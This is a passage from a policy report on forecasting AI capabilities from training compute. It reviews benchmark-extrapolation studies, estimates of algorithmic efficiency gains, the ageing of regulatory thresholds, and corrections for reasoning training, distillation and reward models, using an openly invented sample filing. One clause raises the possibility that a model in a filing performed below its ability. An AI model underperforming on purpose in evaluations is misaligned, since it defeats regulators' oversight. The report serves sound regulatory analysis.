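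| Study | Models in the fit | Models predicted | Distance in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Small runs with one recipe | Larger runs with the same recipe | Up to 6.7 times | Average error of 2.0 points on 12 tests |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Cheaper Pythia models | The largest Pythia model | Up to about 100 times | Error of about 10 per cent in the negative log pass rate |
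| Montgomery and colleagues | Two sizes of Llama 2 | A larger Llama 2 | About 5 times | Average error of 1.9 points on three tasks |
| Montgomery and colleagues | Two sizes of Llama 2 | Four models from other developers | From a third of the smallest to 13 times the largest | Average error of 6.8 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Thousands of models from many developers | Later models, upper limit only | Within the fitted range | Curve held on four of six tests |

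The training recipe can matter more than compute, so two models with the same compute figure in a filing could have very different abilities. In the Pythia experiments, the pass rate on GSM8K with a few attempts levels off at about 14 per cent, however much compute one adds. The Apple team's larger models used similar compute to the largest Pythia model and scored near 60 per cent on the same test, judging by the size of the reported errors. The two teams tested their models differently, but a tenth of the Apple training data was worked mathematics. When the Apple team trained another series only on C4, a collection of web text, those models still improved at general questions but did no better than chance on code and mathematics.

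Averages are also easier to predict than single subjects. The Apple team checked how well the score on each subject of MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, predicts the overall score. Computer security scores accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in overall scores and college biology for 95, but college chemistry for only 40 and professional law for none. Small models probably score near chance on the harder subjects, which would hide any trend. Krajewski and colleagues left out scores less than five points above chance for a similar reason. They also found that each test has a minimum amount of compute below which forecasts are unreliable.

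The test conditions also affect the result. Montgomery and colleagues put up to 511 worked examples before each question. Scores rose steeply with the first few examples, then levelled off, and collapsed when the text exceeded the length the model could handle.

### What a developer can forecast and a regulator cannot

A developer planning a large run has usually trained a series of small models with nearly the same recipe and tested them all in the same way. The main difficulty is that the final run may be a hundred or a thousand times larger than those in the series. A regulator with one compute total may have a comparison model closer in scale, but trained with a different recipe. Llama 3.1 405B, whose details are public, used almost a third as much compute as the sample model's pre-training, but another company trained it two years earlier, on different data and by different methods.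 The evidence so far suggests that the regulator's forecast is less reliable. Forecasts within a family of models have held up across a 100-fold difference in scale, while the forecast for Gemma 2 2B missed by 26 points across a difference of only about threefold.

If developers reported their small runs, the regulator would have the same advantage they do. For the sample filing, a useful series might be runs of 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations. Together they would use less than 1 per cent of the full run's compute, and most developers will have trained something similar for their own planning. The largest is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold, so neither threshold would bring the small runs to a regulator's attention. For each run, the regulator would want the parameter and token counts, the data mixture, and the scores on a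 fixed set of tests, including how often the model solved each problem.

With that series, the regulator could make its own forecast and compare it with the results in the filing. Suppose the forecast from the small runs is 78 per cent, as in the earlier example, and the developer reports 60. The small runs may have been a poor guide, the developer may have tested the final model carelessly, or the model may have performed below its ability. A reported score of 90 per cent could mean that test questions leaked into the training data or that the developer changed its methods between the small runs and the large one.

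Scores on a second test can help separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues used models' scores on an older mathematics test to predict their scores on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems became public in February 2025. Models released after that did slightly better than predicted, as would be expected if some had been trained on the problems, but across 90 models the difference could easily have been due to chance. A regulator could run the same check on the scores in a filing, although with a single model it could detect only a large discrepancy.

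A developer could choose which small runs to report and leave out those that point to an alarming result. An auditor could guard against this by repeating one of the small runs on the developer's data. A run of 10^23 operations would occupy 1,000 H100s for a little over three days at 35 per cent utilisation.

If the developer gave the small models no further training, the series would still describe only pre-training. That would matter little on MMLU-Pro, because Zhang and colleagues found that models score close to the attainable limit right after pre-training. On mathematics and instruction-following, they score far below that limit, and reinforcement learning for reasoning can raise the final model's scores well above the forecast.

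### Dangerous capabilities

The four studies fit curves to tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, translation and short programming problems. None of these tests measures the ability to carry out cyberattacks or work with pathogens. MMLU includes some related questions, on computer security and biology, but answering a multiple-choice question about a type of software flaw is much easier than finding such a flaw in an unfamiliar program and exploiting it.

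A curve for general ability also may not apply to dangerous skills. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the scores on their six tests to three underlying factors, only the first rose clearly with compute. The other two, which describe how models of similar overall strength differ, stayed almost flat. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, compute will help predict how good a model is at most things, but not whether it is unusually good at breaking into networks. Results from the models trained on C4 suggest that the training data matter more for that.

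A regulator could build the missing curve by testing the same series of small runs for the skill that concerns it. Small models will fail nearly all realistic attacks, so the tests would need to record success at single steps, or the probability each model assigns to a reference solution. The developer or an auditor could run the tests without publishing their contents. Until someone checks such a curve against a finished model, a forecast of cyber or biological skill from training compute remains a guess based on general ability.

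## Correcting for gains in algorithmic efficiency

Developers get more out of each operation in late 2026 than they did in 2023, because their methods and data have improved. A curve based on older models therefore tends to underrate a new one. Analysts correct for this by converting a run's compute into effective compute:

effective compute = C × g^t

The correction multiplies the training compute, C, by g^t, where t is the number of years since a reference date and g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If g is 3, the compute needed for a given performance falls to a third each year, so one operation in October 2026 achieves as much as 27 did in October 2023, the month of the first US reporting rule. The hard part is choosing g, since published estimates run from about 2 to 60. Because t is an exponent, a twofold difference in g becomes an eightfold difference in a three-year correction.

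The method comes from research on image classification. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the compute needed to train a model to the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

### Estimates from losses, test scores and experiments

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss and let each model's parameters (N) and training tokens (D) count for more the later it appeared:

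effective parameters = N × e^(p × t)
effective tokens = D × e^(q × t)

They then fitted p and q to the losses. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate p + q. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, usually rounded to 3, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The two- to sixfold gain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also comes from a 2024 study.

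This 2024 estimate is now mostly out of date, as its data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training. It was also unreliable from the start, because compute rose steadily over the same years, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. The fit also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by one of the researchers behind the estimate, calls this assumption "clearly false". It mentions a critique by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, and gives a wider interval from updated data, 1.5 to 64 times a year.

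Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of losses. They placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, on which a model scores 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. They then assumed:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is what extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but shared a recipe, and had enough data for only three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Given that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so:

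g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Small errors in k change g a lot, because k divides the exponent. Estimating from Llama 2 alone would give a g of 4, and from Llama 3.1 alone a g of 20. The full range is 1 to 50. Tracking the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives a g of about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

Neither fit shows what caused the improvement. To find out, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the individual savings together gave a predicted 21.7-fold advantage over an older type of network, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold because the savings overlap. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain by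 2023, most of which these experiments did not explain.

### Catching up with an existing model

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher rate, with the compute needed to reach a given capability falling 16- to 60-fold a year. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI. It scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten tests. For each of a dozen levels on the index, it drew a line through the models that reached the level with less compute than any before them. Compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold in an average weighted by judgement, rounded up to 60 in the title. MIRI's overall estimate is about 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

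This rate describes catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that some model already has. Followers have an advantage over the first developer because they know the capability is achievable and can train on a stronger model's answers. Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models at a given amount of compute. Nobody can observe it directly, because that would require comparing a new model with one that nobody built, such as a far larger model trained with 2023 methods. Researchers have to estimate that model's performance by extrapolating from smaller ones.

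The analyst needs the frontier rate for a run as large as the one in the sample filing, because a rate of 60 would credit the developer with savings that only followers get. The catch-up rate is better when a small developer reports a run far below the threshold and the regulator wants to know whether the model could match a leading one from two years ago.

The catch-up figures have problems too, with rates at individual levels ranging from 2 to 30,000 times a year. Epoch AI illustrates how such numbers arise with GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that would be a gain of more than 200 million times. Two unusually compute-intensive models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, also raise the average. Removing them, in response to a commenter's objection, lowered the average from 57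 to 44 but left the median at 16.

Other objections in the comments are harder to answer. Newer models may have seen more of the test questions, and many of them reason at length before answering, which replaces training compute with inference compute. The reasoning problem also affects MIRI's own check on its result. A Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba beat a Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the older model's training compute. That is in line with a 40-fold efficiency gain per year, but the newer model used many more tokens per answer. Still, the two models performed very similarly before post-training, so a large reduction in pre-training compute remains.

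### Gains that depend on the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress when they compared models of different sizes. Their experiments included the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, and the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and has replaced the LSTM in nearly all large language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the trend is extended to the larger runs of 2017, the gap grows to about 77 times.

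A change in how developers size their models had a similar effect. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most extra compute on parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that tokens should grow just as fast. The two rules give much the same model at small scale and drift apart as compute grows. For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the level that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, they estimate these gains over an LSTM:

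| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year |

The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, which is smaller than the improvement in chips over a decade.

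No single g holds for all runs, because the gain depends on both compute and the methods one starts from. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so the yearly gain from that baseline is zero. A quoted g is therefore incomplete unless the analyst also names the starting point.

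*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that a constant multiplier is the wrong model and offers an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is the training compute. Better algorithms help a developer if T is above A, but if T is below A it needs more compute before they help. But the paper suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up. If so, a developer with a reason to keep its runs small might look for and find methods that suit small runs.

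The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extend the results across several orders of magnitude. They also leave out better training data, which may matter more than better networks. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) compares switching from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, with switching from a 2019 text collection to a 2025 one. Patel and Han write that a "naive interpretation" of their result is that better data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. The token count in a filing does not reveal such improvements, which may also help small runs more than a new network design does.

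### Estimates from 2026

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge. They separated the effect of compute from progress shared by all developers, lasting differences between developers, and factors specific to each model. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year when measured between the midpoints of their first and last periods. On the hardest competition mathematics problems, the total reduction was 11-fold.

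Epoch AI's essay estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. This estimate includes gains from post-training, so adding a separate correction for post-training would count those gains twice. It is also a personal judgement that, according to the essay, might change from day to day.

| Source | Basis | Yearly gain | Uncertainty |
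|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Losses, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.8 to 6.3; later 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 tests | about 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extended to 2023 | 2.1 | Sensitive to the assumed effect of scale |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, around a guess of 20 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | Shared progress only |
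| Epoch AI | Judgement from the literature | about 10 | 2 to 50 |

Several of these figures lie close to 3, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes this point about three well-known figures: the 2024 estimate from losses, Anthropic head Dario Amodei's guess of about 4, and an estimate of about 3 based on falling prices. The first two concern training, and the paper argues that both are misleading, for different reasons. The third concerns the cost of running models, and the paper attributes the fall in that cost mostly to distillation. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that estimates of the rate still differ by an order of magnitude. He found that the rate accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in his answer to whether AI research could come to accelerate itself.

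### The correction for the sample filing

The sample run ended in late 2026, about three years after the reference date. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, the correction is 3^3 = 27, and at a factor of 6 a year it is 6^3 = 216. The 1.2 × 10^26 operations of pre-training are then equivalent to 3.2 × 10^27 or 2.6 × 10^28 operations at October 2023 efficiency. The full range of 1 to 50 a year would allow corrections from a factor of 1, which is no correction, to a factor of 125,000.

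The gap between 27 and 216 shrinks once the analyst converts compute into ability, because ability grows with the logarithm of compute. On the 2025 scale, a factor of 27 adds 0.168 × ln(27) = 0.55 units, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A factor of 216 adds 0.90 units, about the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The loss formula gives a similar result. With the replication's constants and the extra compute split evenly between parameters and tokens, the estimated loss falls from 1.882 to 1.853 for a factor of 27 and to 1.842 for a factor of 216. On the invented test curve from the previous section, these losses correspond to scores of 61 and 64 per cent respectively, instead of 55.

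An analyst can therefore do better by skipping effective compute and adding the yearly gain in capability directly. The value of g ranges from 4 to 20 depending on which Llama family k is taken from, but the gain in capability at constant compute ranges only from 0.26 to 0.40 units a year. Choosing a recent comparison model also helps, because corrections based on yearly rates of 3 and 6 differ by a factor of two over one year but by a factor of eight over three.

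### How a fixed threshold ages

The table uses the same factors to estimate the compute a developer would need in October 2026 to match an October 2023 run at the threshold of 10^26 operations. Costs assume H100 chips at 35 per cent utilisation and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed in October 2026 | Cost of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | $120 million to $240 million |
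| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $4.5 million to $9 million |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $560,000 to $1.1 million |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 | $560 to $1,100 |

The last row shows the problem with extending a short-run rate. It implies that in just over two weeks, a single H100 could match a training run larger than almost any from 2023. No published result comes close. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that even their much lower rate gave no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones.

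The rows for 3 and 6 are plausible, and the amounts of compute in both are well below every general threshold in force. At a threefold efficiency gain per year, the compute needed to match a model that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 fell below the EU's 10^25 threshold after about two years and one month. At a sixfold gain, it fell below the threshold after about fifteen months. Smaller developers can then build models as capable as those the 2023 rule was written for without having to report them.

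The largest developers also use the more efficient methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that greater efficiency widens access to existing capabilities and also improves the performance of the developers with the most compute, who will usually reach new and dangerous capabilities first. In October 2026, a run at the threshold of 10^26 operations has the effective compute of a 2023 run of between 2.7 × 10^27 and 2.2 × 10^28 operations. The threshold still covers the most capable models, but even the weakest model it covers is now far stronger than one trained with 10^26 operations in 2023.

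Studies disagree about how much small developers gain from algorithmic efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest they gain little, because the big savings appear only in large runs. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute a major developer had used to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold within their data, or 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Better data and help from larger models can explain much of the difference, since Gundlach and colleagues' experiments cover neither. A regulator worried about small developers should give more weight to the evidence from actual models, though a modest score on a multiple-choice test is far from a dangerous skill.

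### Secret methods

Every estimate of g is an average over models that researchers could examine. A developer with an unpublished method can be far ahead of that average while reporting ordinary compute, parameter and token counts. If the sample developer's method made pre-training ten times as efficient as the public trend, its effective compute with g at 3 a year would be 3.2 × 10^28 instead of 3.2 × 10^27, but its filing would be the same. Outside testers would soon notice the difference in a released model, but the regulator has no outside evidence about an unreleased one, so secret methods are the worst case for this kind of inference.

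Developers do differ by this much. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and that DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, so a developer's past models don't reliably predict the efficiency of its next one. Small models seem to have the largest advantages, although the link with size was not statistically significant. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models, which suggests that efficiency differences matter less for a run as large as the sample one, but the data stop in March 2025 and include only released models.

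A regulator could ask the developer to train small models with both its old and its new recipe and report how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same loss. The regulator would need these comparisons at several sizes. Suppose the new recipe is 3 times as efficient at 10^21 operations and 4 times at 10^22. If the advantage keeps growing by a third with each tenfold increase in compute, it will be about 13-fold at 1.2 × 10^26. Small runs could still miss an important method. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Regulators most want to understand the unreleased models of companies with that much compute.

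### Whether updating the threshold solves the problem

Governments can revise their compute thresholds, and both the EU and California already allow for this. Annual revision would correct for much of the algorithmic progress that developers share, because the error that builds up in a year is small compared with the uncertainty about the capabilities of any one model.

A regulator has to decide what a compute threshold is for before setting it, because one threshold can't both keep catching models of a fixed capability and keep catching only the largest runs. The first purpose requires lowering the threshold by a factor of three or more a year as methods improve, while the second requires raising it about fivefold a year, in line with the compute used in the largest runs.

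Lowering the threshold also brings smaller developers under it over time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold lowered to keep matching the capabilities of October 2023 would now apply to runs that cost about $1 million, which many universities and small companies can afford. If the regulator assumed a sixfold yearly gain and the true gain was threefold, the threshold would be eight times too low after three years and would catch many harmless models. If the regulator assumed threefold and the true gain was sixfold, it would be eight times too high.

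A lower threshold works only if the authorities can find the runs. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites efficiency gains of 3 to 60 times a year, argues that thresholds will have to fall as training becomes more efficient. It also argues that dangerous models may eventually need so little compute that developers can train them on small, unmonitored clusters. In the paper's limiting case, one consumer graphics chip is enough, and rules based on compute stop working.

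Revisions to the efficiency correction rely on evidence from models that outsiders have studied, so they lag behind methods that companies have discovered and kept secret. Even a perfectly timed revision would apply one number to all developers, but Mertens and colleagues found 41-fold differences in efficiency between models from the same company.

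## Correcting for post-training, distillation and compute spent in use

Developers can improve a pre-trained model a great deal without adding much to its training compute. They can train it to reason, train it on the output of other models, or give it tools and more time to answer. An estimate based only on pre-training compute misses these gains, so analysts convert each improvement into the amount of pre-training compute that would have had the same effect.

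### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which pre-training compute would have to grow to match its benefit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the improvement.
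3. Estimate C′, the compute a model would need to reach the second score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step needs a curve that relates scores to compute. On the invented curve used earlier, the sample model scores 78 per cent after pre-training, and ten times the compute would bring it to 85 per cent. If reasoning training raises the score to 85 per cent, the gain is about 10. A score of 90 per cent would mean a gain of about 100, and 95 per cent a gain of about 5,000. Small differences in score near the top of a test produce large differences in the gain, so an analyst should use a test on which the model still makes many mistakes.

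Without a curve, an analyst can set a lower limit on the gain by finding a larger model that the improved one beats. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Toolformer could also call a translation system but translated no better than before, so the gain on translation was 1.

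One improvement can therefore have a different gain on each test. Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make an improvement as useful as five times the compute, because extra pre-training helps with a much wider range of tasks. A very large gain may also mean only that pre-training does little for the skill being tested. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned from human demonstrations and ratings, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests.

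### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues applied this method to published results for more than a dozen improvements. Most produced gains above 5, and some above 20. The additional training typically used less than 1 per cent of the original run's compute.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Additional training, as a share of the original | Inference compute, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
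| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on mathematics problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| A scaffold that tries, tests and revises programs | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| Learning from a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

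These numbers are rough. The survey relied on experiments by other researchers, who may have chosen tests that favored their methods. Fitting a simple curve to one set of mathematics results gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues consider some estimates from that exercise implausibly high. Step-by-step reasoning also helped newer models less than it helped the models for which researchers first reported the benefit.

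The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It appeared in December 2023, nine months before OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. Developers now train models to reason step by step, so adding the old gain from prompting them to do so would count the same improvement twice. The additional training also no longer always takes little compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, mentions that xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. In the sample filing, reinforcement learning used a quarter as much compute as pre-training.

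### How reasoning training works

Most reasoning training uses problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with automatic tests. A typical round has five steps:

1. The training software gives the model a batch of problems.
2. The model writes several solutions to each, with its reasoning.
3. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
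4. The software subtracts the average reward for that problem from each solution's reward.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make the better solutions more probable and the worse ones less probable.

Suppose the model writes 16 solutions to a problem and four are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. Training adjusts the model using these values, and the next round uses new solutions from the adjusted model. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, because the training reinforces whatever reasoning led to correct answers.

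If all 16 solutions are wrong, or all are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reasoning training therefore needs problems of suitable difficulty and a base model that already succeeds occasionally. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in one set of experiments, permanently dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90 per cent of the time raised the final results.

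### Two models before and after reasoning training

Epoch AI illustrates the size of the effect with models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Models compared | Test | Before | After | Reinforcement learning compute, as a share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1-high | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 48% | 77% | Probably under 10% (estimate) |
| GPT-4o and o1-high | MATH Level 5, competition mathematics | 50% | 95% | Probably under 10% (estimate) |
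| DeepSeek R1-Zero, before and after 8,000 steps | AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition | 10% | 71% | About 20%, or 3.75% (two estimates) |

The scores are measurements, but OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o or how much compute the additional training took, so Epoch AI offers its best guesses for both. o1-high is o1 set to reason for a long time before it answers, so some of the improvement comes from inference compute, though the scores do not show how much.

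The DeepSeek comparison is cleaner because it follows one model through its training, but published estimates of the reinforcement learning compute differ about fivefold. Epoch AI puts it at a fifth of pre-training compute, while Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75 per cent, or 100,000 hours on H800 chips. If the lower figure compares chip-hours, the share of operations should be even lower, because chips run less efficiently during reinforcement learning. Estimates of how much ability each operation added would therefore differ by at least a factor of five.

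Either figure implies a large return. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI would have gained almost nothing by spending the same compute on more pre-training, and the loss formula supports this. For the sample model, 10 per cent more pre-training compute would lower the estimated loss by about 0.001.

The correction must differ by subject because post-training raises scores much more in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues measured this difference. They also found that base models with more compute often scored lower than smaller ones, but the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. A low score before post-training is therefore weak evidence that the finished model will perform poorly.

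### What a reinforcement learning log can predict

The log of a reinforcement learning run records the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve the problem. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying how it grows, and fitted this S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

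Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 chip-hours and measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems held out of the training set. They fitted a curve to the first half of the run, and the second half followed it closely. From three repetitions of a shorter run, they estimated that the margin of error for the curve's ceiling was about two percentage points.

Other researchers prefer a straight line, on which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared this line with the S-shaped curve on a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. The researchers then continued training to 350 steps, which nearly doubled the compute. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run that also included programming problems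 flattened out, in line with the S-shaped curve.

An invented log for the sample filing shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the fitted curve starts at 30 per cent, has a ceiling of 70 per cent and is halfway between them at 10^25 operations, with B = 1. The straight line passes through the first two points in the table.

| Reinforcement learning compute | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
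|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 54% | 54% |
| 3 × 10^25 (end of the reported run) | 60% | 60% |
| 6 × 10^25 | 64% | 66% |
| 3 × 10^26 | 69% | 80% |

A regulator could use such a log to predict how a half-finished run will end, or to judge whether another few weeks of training would change much. Forecasts further ahead need a run that has visibly begun to level off. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that shorter runs do not reliably reveal the ceiling.

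The operation count alone predicts very little, because the ceiling depends on details of the method. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52 to 61 per cent by using more precise numbers in the model's last layer. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. The sample run is also far larger than any in these experiments. At 10 per cent utilisation, 3 × 10^25 operations would take about 84 million chip-hours on H100s. The longest run that Khatri and colleagues report took 100,000 chip-hours on newer, faster chips.

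Smaller models from the same family can partly make up for this. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Results from the models with up to 32 billion parameters predicted how quickly the largest would learn. They also found that using each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, although using it 100 times did. A filing that reports only a small set of problems could therefore describe a long and effective training run.

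These forecasts mostly concern problems like those in the training set. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, training on mathematics improved programming and science only slightly, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to an Alibaba model and a Google model, and many of their scores in other subjects moved in opposite directions. Even within a subject, gains recorded in the log can fail to carry over to other tests. In some runs by Khatri and colleagues with small batches of problems, scores on the held-back questions kept rising after scores on outside tests had stopped.

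A regulator concerned about cyberattacks may learn more from the list of training problems than from the curve. A rising pass rate is nearly a direct test of hacking ability if the problems are exercises in breaking into computers, but it is little evidence of that ability if they are school mathematics.

### Distillation, synthetic data and reward models

The methods described so far add at least some operations to the model's own count. A developer can also transfer ability from other models, whose training may not appear in the filing.

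DistilBERT, an early example of a distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher, according to Epoch AI. The teacher's probabilities for each possible next token contain more information than the one token that follows, which helps the student learn faster.

A student can also learn from the teacher's written answers. The survey's table includes Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on detailed explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT, which had probably used ten times as much training compute. Davidson and colleagues add that such a student may improve only at the kinds of task in its training examples, although Orca seemed remarkably general.

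The teacher's ability is often a better starting point for estimating a student's ability than the student's own compute. The student of the sample model described earlier was trained with 3 × 10^24 operations. A tenfold gain like Orca's would make it comparable to a model trained with 3 × 10^25. The teacher used 1.5 × 10^26, so a student that matched it would have a 50-fold gain. Imitation alone probably wouldn't take the student much beyond the teacher's ability, but reinforcement learning afterwards could.

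Synthetic data can come from a stronger model or from the model itself. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions, and trained on those that worked. The additional training took about 0.04 per cent of the original compute, yet it helped the smallest model more than moving to a model with 22 times the training compute would have. Much of the benefit came from checking the solutions. In a separate test, a small model trained on a larger one's solutions improved its score from 7.5 to 38.2 per cent with checking, but only to 21.5 per cent without it. A token count would not show whether the developer had checked the synthetic data.

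Developers also use models to build whole practice environments. According to Epoch AI, the developer of Kimi K2 had models produce tools, tasks and marking schemes for post-training. A model that trains in such an environment benefits from this work, but its operation count doesn't include the computation used to produce it.

In reinforcement learning, a reward model can score answers that no program can check. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A good reward model could extend reasoning training to subjects such as biology, where many answers are hard to verify automatically. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats reward quality as something developers can scale up, like model size, and counts the compute spent on judging answers. If the sample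 developer ran its reward model on separate chips and left them out of its filing, the reported 3 × 10^25 operations would understate the compute used and lead to an underestimate of the model's likely capabilities.

The counting rules determine which of these operations a developer must report, but even a complete count would not measure how much the student gained from distillation. An operation used to train a good teacher counts the same as one used to generate answers that are later discarded, though they contribute very differently to the student's ability.

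### Compute spent in use

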